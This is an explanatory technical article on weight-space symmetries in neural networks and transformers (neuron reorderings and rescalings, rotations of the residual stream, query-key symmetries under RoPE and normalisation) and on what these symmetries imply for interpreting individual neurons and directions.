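# Weight-space symmetries and the meaning of neurons and directions in neural networks

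## What are neurons, directions and weight symmetries?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit its data. Many other settings of the weights compute exactly the same function as the trained ones. A weight symmetry is a change from one of these settings to another, so it alters the weights but keeps the output the same on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) collects the known examples. It also covers looser kinds of symmetry, which preserve only the training loss, or preserve the outputs on only part of the data.

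These symmetries matter most to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal parts represent. They might look for a neuron whose value is large whenever the current word is "blue", or for a direction along which a chatbot's internal state moves when the chatbot is about to refuse a request. A weight symmetry can rearrange all of these parts without changing anything a user could notice, which makes it unclear what a finding about them describes.

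### Layers, neurons and coordinates

A simple layer works in two steps. It multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b (the bias). Then it applies a fixed function f to each entry of the result separately:

y = f(Wx + b)

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) starts from this textbook form. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function has to be nonlinear because otherwise stacked layers could be replaced by a single layer, since multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying by their product.

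Because f acts entry by entry, each entry of y is a distinct unit, called a neuron. Row 17 of W holds the incoming weights of neuron 17, and column 17 of the next layer's matrix holds its outgoing weights, which set how strongly it influences that layer.

The values of y on a particular input are the layer's activations. With d neurons, they form a point in a d-dimensional activation space, and researchers can study any direction in that space, not only the d axes. The dot product of an activation and a direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, measures how much of the direction the activation contains. Neuron 17 is the direction with a 1 in place 17 and zeros elsewhere, while a direction with many nonzero entries combines many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat both kinds of direction as cases of a single idea, that networks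 represent features of the input as directions.

A basis is a choice of axes for writing down coordinates. The standard basis is the one the computer uses to store the weights. The same point has different coordinates in another basis, much as rotating the grid on a map changes a town's grid reference without moving the town.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses separate notation for the weights, the function they compute and the activations at one layer, which are easy to confuse. The distinction matters because the weights determine both the function and the activations at every layer, but the function doesn't determine the weights or the activations.

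### A network with two neurons

Take two inputs, two ReLU neurons A and B, and one output:

A = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

B = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

output = 3A − 2B

On the input (2, 1), A is 4 and B is 5, so the output is 12 − 10 = 2. We can swap the neurons by storing B's incoming weights in the top row of the matrix and A's in the row below, then swapping the two outgoing weights to match. The hidden layer is now (5, 4) instead of (4, 5), and the output is −10 + 12 = 2. The swap only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the output stays the same for every input.

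Next, we double B's incoming weights, from (3, −1) to (6, −2), and halve its outgoing weight, from −2 to −1. B's activation becomes 10, its contribution to the output stays at −10, and the output is still 2. The output stays the same for every input, since ReLU(2z) equals 2·ReLU(z) for every z. On the input (−1, 1), for instance, B's weighted sum changes from −4 to −8, ReLU turns both into zero, and the output is 3 either way. Any positive factor would work in place of 2, but a negative factor would not, because it would switch the neuron on for inputs where it used to be off.

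Without the ReLU, the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, so many more changes to the weights leave the output the same. For example, the matrix R with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector in the plane by about 53 degrees. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ gives the output W₂R⁻¹RW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x because R⁻¹ and R cancel. In the example, h changes from (4, 5) to (−1.6, 6.2) and the outgoing weights change from (3, −2) to (3.4, 1.2), but the output is still −5.44 + 7.44 = 2.

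The cancellation works for any invertible matrix, not only rotations like R. For example, a shear that adds B's coordinate to A's changes h to (9, 5) and the outgoing weights to (3, −5), and the output is still 27 − 25 = 2. But with the ReLU back in place, the rotation R changes the network's output, because ReLU turns (−1.6, 6.2) into (0, 6.2).

| Version of the network | Hidden layer on input (2, 1) | Outgoing weights | Output |
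|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 5) | (3, −2) | 2 |
| Neurons swapped | (5, 4) | (−2, 3) | 2 |
| Neurons swapped, B doubled | (10, 4) | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| No ReLU, rotation | (−1.6, 6.2) | (3.4, 1.2) | 2 |
| No ReLU, shear | (9, 5) | (3, −5) | 2 |
| ReLU kept, rotation | (0, 6.2) | (3.4, 1.2) | 7.44 |

Such changes form a group if each has an inverse in the collection and applying any two in succession gives a change that is also in the collection. The invertible linear maps of a d-dimensional space form the general linear group, GL(d). The orthogonal group is the part of GL(d) that preserves lengths and angles. Its members are loosely called rotations, though they include reflections. Zhao and colleagues show that every member of GL(h) is a symmetry of a two-layer network with no nonlinearity and a hidden layer of width h. For ReLU networks, they list only reorderings of the neurons and positive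 rescalings of each one.

A quantity is invariant under a change if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes correspondingly. In the linear network above, the output is invariant and the hidden layer is equivariant, because inserting R into the weights rotates the hidden activation by R. Invariance is always relative to a group. The squared length of the hidden vector is 16 + 25 = 41 before the rotation and 2.56 + 38.44 = 41 after it, but 106 after the shear. Length is therefore meaningful to report for this layer if only rotations are allowed, but arbitrary if every map in GL(2) is allowed.

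### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply an elementwise nonlinearity in some parts of the network but not in others.

The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice, from an attention block and then from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as

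x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and blocks affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

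Attention blocks move information between tokens. A block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices (W_Q, W_K and W_V) map the residual stream down to a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. For each token t, the head scores every token s at or before t by taking the dot product of t's query with s's key and dividing by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax converts these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head uses the shares to average the value vectors, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back up into the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on the individual entries of a query, key or value vector.

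The MLP block is a larger version of the two-neuron network. It computes W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ separately for each token's vector x. Its hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, and the coordinates of that layer are the transformer's neurons. Recent models use variants of this block, such as the gated MLP in Llama 3 and the mixture of expert MLPs in DeepSeek-V3.

That leaves normalisation. Before a block reads from the stream, most models bring the vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, which goes back to *Layer Normalization* (2016), computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries of x. In the form that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives, it then returns

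LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

where γ and β are a learned scale and a learned shift for each coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm as a cheaper substitute. It skips the mean, and the usual transformer version has no shift:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

With every scale set to 1 and every shift set to 0, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 7) into (−1, 1), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.2, 1.4). Multiplying the input by ten changes neither output. In practice, programs add a tiny constant under the square root for numerical stability. *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that RMSNorm has become popular in large transformers.

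Both formulas treat coordinates individually much less than they appear to. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, as Elhage et al. (2021) point out, and one can fold the learned scale and shift into the next matrix. The only remaining step divides each token's vector by a single number. In RMSNorm, that number depends only on the vector's length, which rotations don't change.

### Privileged bases

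With the ReLU, only a few special changes of axes preserved the two-neuron network's function, whereas without it any invertible change would. The standard term for this difference, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, is "privileged basis". Elhage and colleagues say a layer has one when "something about the architecture makes the basis directions special", usually an activation function. Their example of a layer without one is a word embedding, the table that assigns each word a vector. Applying a random invertible matrix M to every word vector and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates.

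"Toy Models of Superposition" reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, and argues that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable in such a basis. Even there, features often don't line up with the axes, though the nonlinearity may encourage them to.

By this definition, the hidden layer of a transformer's MLP has a privileged basis, but the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not. These conclusions follow from the architecture alone, and trained models don't fully match them. Some coordinates of the residual stream carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this pattern to Adam, the optimizer used in training. It therefore makes sense to count a basis as privileged when either the architecture or the training process treats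 its axes differently from other directions.

### What is the meaning a property of?

Most claims about directions come from three tools. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from a model's activations. Researchers add a steering vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. One common way to compute this vector is to take the average activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

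Two sets of weights can compute the same function even if neuron 17 responds to colour words in one and to legal citations in the other. If the two differ only in the order of their neurons, the colour neuron still exists in the second set, perhaps at position 402, and its number is arbitrary. Rotations are a more serious problem. In a space without a nonlinearity, one copy may have a coordinate that tracks only colour words, while every coordinate in the rotated copy tracks a mixture of colour, law and many other things. A researcher who reads single coordinates will find a clean concept in the first copy but not in the second, even though no test of inputs and outputs could tell the copies apart.

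Yao and colleagues propose a strict rule for such cases. If changing the weights without changing the function alters a quantity computed from the activations, that quantity belongs to the parameterization and not to the model. The rule is hard to dispute as a test of what can be a fact about the function. But some of what it excludes may still be worth knowing, because an account of how one copy does its computation can be true and useful even if another copy does the same job differently. A finding about a neuron or a direction might therefore describe the function, this copy's way of computing it, or only the axes in which the numbers happen to be stored.

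The choice affects which methods make sense. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe two research traditions, one that looks for specialised single units and one that looks for directions across the whole population. They argue that if the axes defined by single units are arbitrary, studying those units reveals no more than studying random directions, but if the axes are privileged, rotation-invariant methods miss real structure.

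## Which changes to a transformer's weights leave its function unchanged?

Whether single units deserve study depends partly on how freely we can change a model's coordinates without changing its function. That freedom varies across the parts of a transformer, but nearly all of the symmetries come from the construction used on the two-neuron network, which puts an invertible map M into the matrix that writes to an internal space and M⁻¹ into the matrix that reads from it. The two cancel if M commutes with the operation the model applies in between. That operation is an elementwise nonlinearity in an MLP block and normalisation in the residual stream. The simplest kind of attention head applies no operation in between, so any invertible M works.

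### MLP blocks

An MLP block computes W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Suppose we replace W₁ with MW₁, b₁ with Mb₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output stays the same on every input if

f(Mz) = M f(z) for every vector z

because W₂M⁻¹ f(Mz) is then W₂M⁻¹M f(z), which is W₂ f(z). The maps that pass through f in this way are closely related to what researchers call its intertwiner group. Zhao and colleagues give a slightly more general rule, in which f may turn M into a different map and W₂ absorbs that one instead. Squared ReLU, for example, turns a scaling by c into a scaling by c², so the outgoing weights have to shrink by c².

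Reorderings always satisfy the rule because f acts on every entry in the same way, and each MLP block can have its own order. The other allowed changes depend on f. With ReLU, each neuron can be scaled by any positive factor, as in the two-neuron network. With tanh, each neuron can change sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, allows neither rescaling nor sign flips. It multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Doubling the input doesn't double the output, since GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95 rather than 1.68. For large z, GELU(z) almost equals z, so scaling the input by a positive factor c could only scale the output by c, and the bend near zero rules out every positive c except 1. Negative factors fail for the same reason as with ReLU. In general, a GELU block therefore allows only reorderings of its neurons.

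Gated blocks such as SwiGLU, the kind in Llama 3, have an extra matrix:

W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth nonlinearity similar to GELU. Each neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which goes through SiLU, and a linear branch, which doesn't. We can multiply row i of W_up by any nonzero number and divide column i of W_down by the same number without changing the output. The number can be negative, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. A neuron that is strongly positive on French text in one copy of a model could be strongly negative on it in another. The rows of W_gate can't be rescaled this way. To reorder the neurons, we have to reorder the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down in the same way.

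No commonly used nonlinearity commutes with a general rotation, so rotating its input is not equivalent to rotating its output. *GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for rotations that make a model easier to store at low numerical precision. It can rotate an MLP's hidden layer after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in W_down. But it can't merge the rotation itself into the weights before the nonlinearity, so the model has to apply that rotation each time it runs.

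### Attention heads

A head scores token s for token t by taking the dot product of a query and a key:

(W_Q x_t)ᵀ (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

This formula leaves out the division by the square root of the head's dimension, d_head, because it doesn't affect the argument. The formula depends on the two matrices only through their product W_QᵀW_K. For any M in GL(d_head), we can replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with M⁻ᵀW_K, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹, and the product stays the same because W_QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

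The query (1, 2) and the key (3, −1) have a dot product of 3 − 2 = 1. Multiplying the query's first coordinate by ten and dividing the key's by ten gives (10, 2) and (0.3, −1), whose dot product is still 1. The query now looks as if its first coordinate dominates, but the head attends exactly as before.

Values and outputs have the same freedom. If a_ts is the share of attention that token t gives to token s, the head adds

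W_O Σ_s a_ts W_V x_s

to the residual stream. The shares are plain numbers, so a map on the value vectors passes straight through the sum. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ changes nothing for any N in GL(d_head), and N need not have anything to do with M. The block adds up the outputs of its heads, so we can also reorder the heads, as long as each one keeps its four matrices together.

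When a symmetry transforms a matrix's outputs, it must transform the matrix's bias in the same way. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write this out for rotations in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, and use the rotations to bring models closer together before merging them. Biases also add symmetries. Adding a fixed vector c to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, q·c, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, list this shift of the key bias among the symmetries that reorderings don't cover. A value bias is also redundant. Because the attention shares add up to 1, it contributes the same vector to every token, and the block's output bias could supply that vector instead.

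Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *GaugeQuant* notes that all the heads in a group must then share one rotation of the values. The same constraint applies to any other choice of N, and to M. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values therefore has 8 independent choices of N and 8 of M.

For typical attention weights, no other changes leave the function unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem from earlier work about two attention blocks that compute the same function. If every matrix in both blocks has full rank, and no two heads within a block have the same product W_QᵀW_K, then the blocks have the same number of heads, and some combination of head reorderings and invertible maps turns one into the other. Randomly drawn weights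 satisfy both conditions with probability 1. Tran and colleagues prove a more general result by multiplying out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of exponentials that equals zero on every input. They then show that heads with different scoring rules can't cancel one another in such a sum.

Wang and Wang (2026) arrived at the same group in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* and checked it on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes from outside it produced large errors. Such a test can cover only the changes someone tries, so the claim that no change outside the group preserves the function depends on the proofs.

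The symmetry in attention heads also applies to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that trains few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices with a small inner dimension r. Replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA leaves W + BA unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix M. With r = 16, each adapted matrix therefore has r² = 256 redundant dimensions, and the individual rows of A have no meaning without a further convention. With r = 1, only the scale and sign are arbitrary, so the adapter has a definite direction it reads from and another it writes to.

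### Rotary position embeddings and query-key normalisation

Attention needs information about word order, and the way a model provides it can shrink the query-key group. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Tran and colleagues point out that this leaves the group unchanged, because it only changes the input to the attention blocks.

Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed in each plane. If R(t) is the combined rotation at position t, the score becomes

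(R(t)q)ᵀ (R(s)k) = qᵀ R(s − t) k

so it depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions. But a rotation now stands between W_Q and W_K, and most choices of M no longer cancel.

Yao and colleagues derive the ones that do. Suppose we multiply W_Q by M and W_K by M′. To preserve every score, we need

Mᵀ R(τ) M′ = R(τ) for every distance τ

At distance zero, R is the identity, so M′ must equal M⁻ᵀ as before. Substituting this gives R(τ)M′ = M′R(τ), so M′ must commute with the rotations at every distance. Because the planes turn at different speeds, M′ can't mix them. Within a plane, the only invertible maps that commute with rotations are rotations, uniform scalings and combinations of the two. Reflections don't commute with rotations, as *FPTQuant* (2025) notes. The paper presents another low-precision method, which merges scaled rotations of this kind into the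 query and key weights.

The earlier example illustrates the restriction. Suppose the query (1, 2) and the key (3, −1) lie in one plane, and the two tokens are far enough apart for RoPE to turn the key by 90 degrees relative to the query. The key becomes (1, 3) and the score is 7. After the tenfold stretch, the key (0.3, −1) turns into (1, 0.3), and its dot product with the query (10, 2) is 10.6. The stretch therefore preserves the score of 1 at distance zero but changes the score at this distance. Doubling the whole query and halving the whole key preserves both scores.

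Each plane therefore contributes one angle and one scale. A head of dimension 64 has 32 planes, so its query-key symmetry group shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. If two planes rotated at the same speed, they could mix, and the group would be larger. Some models apply RoPE to only part of each head, and the unrotated coordinates keep their full general linear group. RoPE also removes the freedom to shift the key bias, because a rotated bias affects different positions differently. Values and outputs keep all of GL(d_head) because RoPE is not applied to them.

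In a RoPE model, it therefore makes sense to ask what a particular plane of a head does. Its rotation speed identifies it, and no symmetry mixes it with the others. The plane's scale and the two axes inside it are still arbitrary. Tran and colleagues also conclude that RoPE attention can represent more functions with the same number of weights, because fewer settings of those weights compute the same function. They offer this as a reason for RoPE's popularity, though the additional functions aren't necessarily useful.

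Some recent models also normalise each query and key, usually with RMSNorm, before taking the dot product. W_Q and W_K can then each be multiplied by a different positive number with no effect. A map that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths of different queries by different factors, and no fixed change to the keys can make up for that. Apart from the rescalings, only rotations applied to queries and keys together leave the function unchanged, and RoPE limits these to one angle per plane.

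The learned gains that usually follow this normalisation restrict the group further, because they multiply each coordinate separately just before the dot product and no later matrix can absorb them. If the gains all differ, the only remaining symmetries are swaps and sign changes of coordinates, apart from trade-offs between the gains themselves. Such a head's queries and keys therefore have a privileged basis, even though no elementwise nonlinearity acts on them.

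### The residual stream

Every block reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so changing the stream's coordinates means editing the whole model. We begin with a model that uses RMSNorm before each block and before the final output. The learned gains generally don't commute with a rotation, so we first fold each gain γᵢ into column i of the matrix that follows. If W is the resulting matrix and x is the residual stream vector, the model then computes W x / RMS(x) at each of these points.

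Now choose a rotation R. We multiply everything that writes to the stream by R on the left: the token and position embeddings, W_O in every head, W₂ in every MLP, and the output biases. We multiply everything that reads from the stream by R⁻¹ on the right: W_Q, W_K, W_V, W₁ and the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. If the stream holds Rx where it used to hold x, a block receives

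W R⁻¹ R x / RMS(Rx) = W x / RMS(x)

because a rotation doesn't change the length of x. The block computes what it did before, writes the result rotated by R, and the stream becomes Rx + R·(update), which is R times its old value. Step by step, the whole stream rotates and the output stays the same.

*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, attributes this symmetry to matrix multiplications combined with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. The skip connections also force every layer to use the same R. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives each layer its own rotation, but only by building an extra rotation into each skip connection, which changes the architecture.

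We can also rescale the whole residual stream. If we multiply everything that writes to the stream by a positive number c, RMSNorm divides c out, so the matrices that read from it can stay as they are. The stabilising constant in RMSNorm makes this very slightly inexact.

Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the function of a transformer that uses RMSNorm. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. A reading matrix can undo the doubling, but RMSNorm now divides the first vector by 1.44 times as much as before and the second by 1.71 times as much, and no single matrix can correct both. To leave the function unchanged, a map M must multiply the length of every vector by the same factor, and only a rotation times a scale does that.

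Because blocks read the residual stream through normalisation, its symmetry group is the orthogonal group and one scale, not GL(d). *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage et al.) makes a well-known claim that is too broad: that transforming the stream by an "arbitrary full-rank linear transformation" could give an identical function. That would be true if blocks read the stream directly. The paper's own test used a random rotation, which is in the orthogonal group. Elhage and colleagues multiplied it into every matrix of a trained model whose RMSNorm had a single gain for all coordinates. The test loss, initially about 3.02, rose by much less than it varies between random seeds.

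LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the part of x that points along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation remains a symmetry only if it keeps that direction fixed. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, the remaining rotations form SO(d − 1), the group of rotations of the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the all-ones vector. LayerNorm also lets blocks write anything along the all-ones direction without affecting the output, because every read discards that part of x.

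We can use this freedom to recover the lost rotations. If we remove the all-ones part from everything that writes to the stream, the stream's mean is always zero, and LayerNorm gives the same result as RMSNorm. We can then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm and rotate freely. Because this changes the architecture as well as the weights, Tran and colleagues say that the full rotation symmetry holds strictly only for RMSNorm models.

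Two common designs interfere with folding the gains. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gain into only one of these roles makes them differ, so the rotated model has to store two matrices. In older models such as BERT, normalisation acts on the stream itself after each addition, so the skip connection carries the gains and no matrix on that path can absorb them. Unless the gains are equal, the stream's coordinates become privileged, and only reorderings and similar discrete changes, rather than all rotations, still leave the function unchanged.

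Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, construct a symmetry group for a whole language model. They keep the gains, so the only changes they allow to the residual stream are reorderings, and each gain moves with its coordinate. Their group also reorders the vocabulary, but this relabels the model's outputs, so it isn't a weight symmetry in the sense used here. They say that their group isn't the largest possible, since it omits, for example, rescaling a gain and compensating in the next matrix.

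Wang and Wang describe a whole model's symmetry group as a product of one group per layer, which leaves out the residual rotation because it changes all layers together. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a whole deep transformer. The symmetries given here all preserve the function, but the list has been proved complete only for single attention blocks and, as Zhao and colleagues report, for some simpler networks, such as those with tanh neurons.

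### Symmetries at special weights

Some settings of the weights have symmetries that most lack. Suppose two neurons in an MLP have identical incoming weights and biases. Their activations are always equal, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, and we can shift any amount of outgoing weight from one neuron to the other without changing the function. Even a GELU block, which otherwise allows only reorderings, gains a continuous symmetry this way. Likewise, two heads with the same W_QᵀW_K attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, so only the sum of their W_O W_V products matters. This is why the theorem on attention has to exclude such heads.

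If a ReLU neuron never switches on, its outgoing weights have no effect, and its incoming weights can change freely as long as it stays off. After RMSNorm with folded gains, every input to an MLP has length √d, so a neuron with incoming weights w never switches on if its bias is below −‖w‖√d. Zhao and colleagues give a minimal example, a ReLU neuron with one input and an incoming weight of 0. It outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other.

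Exact duplicate neurons almost never arise by chance, since the slightest change to either one makes them differ. A dead ReLU neuron, however, usually stays dead after a small change to the weights. Zhao and colleagues review experiments on ReLU networks that found such hidden symmetries less often in wider networks and more often in deeper ones. They also cite a proof that, in two-layer networks, reorderings and positive scalings are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary.

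Duplicate neurons can also connect weight settings that are otherwise far apart. In a tanh network with no redundant neurons, the reordered copies of a solution are isolated from one another. The survey describes a result showing that one extra neuron per layer joins them into a single connected set. The extra neuron can duplicate an existing one, and the outgoing weights can then shift gradually from the original to the duplicate. Once the original has no outgoing weight left, its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. In this way, two neurons can swap positions while the output stays the same throughout.

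### How much freedom does a model have?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, heads of dimension 64 and MLPs with 3,072 neurons. For the count, we replace its LayerNorm with RMSNorm, fold in the gains and leave out biases.

Each of the 144 heads has two copies of GL(64), each with 64² dimensions, for a total of 2 × 144 × 64² = 1,179,648 continuous dimensions. Wang and Wang likewise report over 1.1 million for a model with 110 million parameters. A rotation of the residual stream has one angle for every pair of axes, which adds 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 dimensions. The overall scale adds one more, bringing the total to 1,474,177.

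The MLPs add no dimensions of continuous symmetry, since GPT-2 uses GELU, but the neurons in each MLP can be ordered in 3072! ways, a number with 9,382 digits. The heads in each layer can also be ordered in 12! ways, about 479 million.

These figures depend heavily on the design. With RoPE, each head would have 64 + 4,096 symmetry dimensions instead of 8,192, and the total for the heads would fall to 599,040. LayerNorm would reduce the rotations of the residual stream to 293,761 dimensions. ReLU would add a free scale for each of the 36,864 neurons. Key and value biases would add 9,216 dimensions each.

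The dimensions of the continuous symmetries add up to only about 1.2% of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, but these symmetries affect almost every space in the model. Kozyra and Bronstein built a program that reads a model's code and finds the sets of coordinates that can be reordered independently. It finds 301 in GPT-2 small: the residual stream, a query-key space and a value space for each head, and 12 MLP hidden layers. With RMSNorm, reorderings are only a small part of a continuous group in 289 of these spaces, so the function doesn't determine their individual coordinates. In the 12 MLP layers, reorderings are the whole group, so a neuron keeps its identity even if its position changes. All these equivalent settings have the same training loss, although Adam's behavior isn't the same for all of them.

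The table lists the groups for typical weights, with gains folded in wherever the design allows it.

| Site | Group | Source of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | Reorderings | GELU acts on each coordinate and lets no scaling through |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Reorderings and positive scalings | ReLU acts on each coordinate |
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | Reorderings and nonzero scalings of the linear branch | The gate's nonlinearity and the entry-by-entry product |
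| Queries and keys, no RoPE | GL(d_head) | None |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | One scaled rotation per plane | The map must commute with the position rotations |
| Queries and keys, normalised without gains, no RoPE | O(d_head), and a separate positive scale for W_Q and W_K | Normalisation divides by length |
| Values and outputs | GL(d_head) | None, but grouped heads share one map |
| Heads in a layer | Reorderings | Each head's matrices must stay together, as must groups that share keys and values |
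| Residual stream, RMSNorm | O(d) and one positive scale | Normalisation divides by length, and skip connections force one map on all layers |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Orthogonal maps that keep the all-ones direction, one positive scale, and free writing along that direction | Mean subtraction, in addition to the restrictions for RMSNorm |
| LoRA factors of rank r | GL(r) | None |

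## Do nonlinearities make individual neurons special?

Elementwise nonlinearities rule out most rotations, so an MLP's neurons keep their identity in every equivalent copy of the model, at least for typical weights. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes each nonlinearity allows. They suggest that, for ReLU networks, the result could justify the common practice of interpreting individual neurons.

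### Which maps pass through an elementwise function?

Suppose a function σ acts separately on each of n coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues define its intertwiner group as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z

This is the more general form of the rule for MLP blocks, where the outgoing weights cancel B instead of A. To find B, we feed in the axis vectors one by one, which gives B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on every entry. This works whenever σ(I) is invertible. For ReLU, σ(I) is I.

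To see why rotations drop out, take the derivative of entry i with respect to coordinate z_j. If σ′ is the slope of σ, the rule becomes

σ′(a_i1 z₁ + … + a_in z_n) · a_ij = b_ij · σ′(z_j)

Because A is invertible, row i has at least one nonzero entry. Let a_ij be one such entry, and hold z_j fixed so that the right side is constant. If the row had a second nonzero entry a_ik, we could vary z_k and make the sum on the left take every real value. The slope of σ would then be the same everywhere, so σ would be a straight line. If σ is not a straight line, each row of A therefore has only one nonzero entry, and these entries are in different columns because A is invertible. So A can only reorder the coordinates and scale each one separately. The proof covers every σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points.

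The shape of σ determines which scalings survive:

| Function | Allowed before it (A) | Equivalent after it (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every invertible matrix | A |
| ReLU | Reorderings and positive scalings | A |
| Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope | Reorderings and positive scalings | A |
| Sigmoid | Reorderings | A |
| GELU | Reorderings | A |
| Gaussian bump | Reorderings and sign changes | A with its minus signs removed |
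| Power xᵈ, with d of at least 2 | Reorderings and nonzero scalings | A with each entry raised to the power d |

The sigmoid has slightly more symmetries than its row shows, because the definition covers only matrices. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), we can flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's incoming and outgoing weights if we also adjust the next layer's bias.

The group also doesn't measure how strongly a nonlinearity pushes training towards particular axes, because it includes only exact symmetries. For example, a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.9 for negative inputs is almost linear, but it has the same group as ReLU.

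### What the ReLU group singles out

Each neuron has a ray, the half-line from the origin along its positive axis. By Theorem 3.3 of the paper, the ReLU group consists of exactly the linear maps that permute these n rays. Maps in the group permute the rays because reordering neurons swaps them and positive scaling slides points along them. Conversely, a linear map that permutes the rays must send each axis vector to a positive multiple of an axis vector, so it reorders the neurons and scales them by positive factors.

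The second half of the theorem shows why this singles out neurons. If we knew the group but not the axes, we could look for a finite set of rays that the group only permutes. Every ray in such a set lies along a neuron's axis, in the positive or negative direction. A direction with two nonzero coordinates can't belong to one, because rescaling a neuron can turn it into infinitely many others. For example, scaling the first neuron by 2, 3 or 4 turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), (3, 1) or (4, 1), which all point in different directions. So in a ReLU layer, "neuron A" has a fixed meaning, up to its position and scale, but "halfway between neurons A and B" does not.

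This half of the theorem fails for GELU because reorderings alone can move a direction to only finitely many places. Every direction therefore belongs to a finite set that the group permutes, and the all-ones direction doesn't move at all. In GPT-2's MLP layers, symmetry makes every direction well defined, including the neurons. Neurons still differ from other directions because GELU acts on each neuron separately.

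Rescaling a GELU neuron is only a rough symmetry, even though GELU resembles ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues measured how far GELU(λx) is from λ·GELU(x) for standard Gaussian inputs. For large λ, the root-mean-square difference is about 0.127λ.

### Rotating a layer and counting concepts

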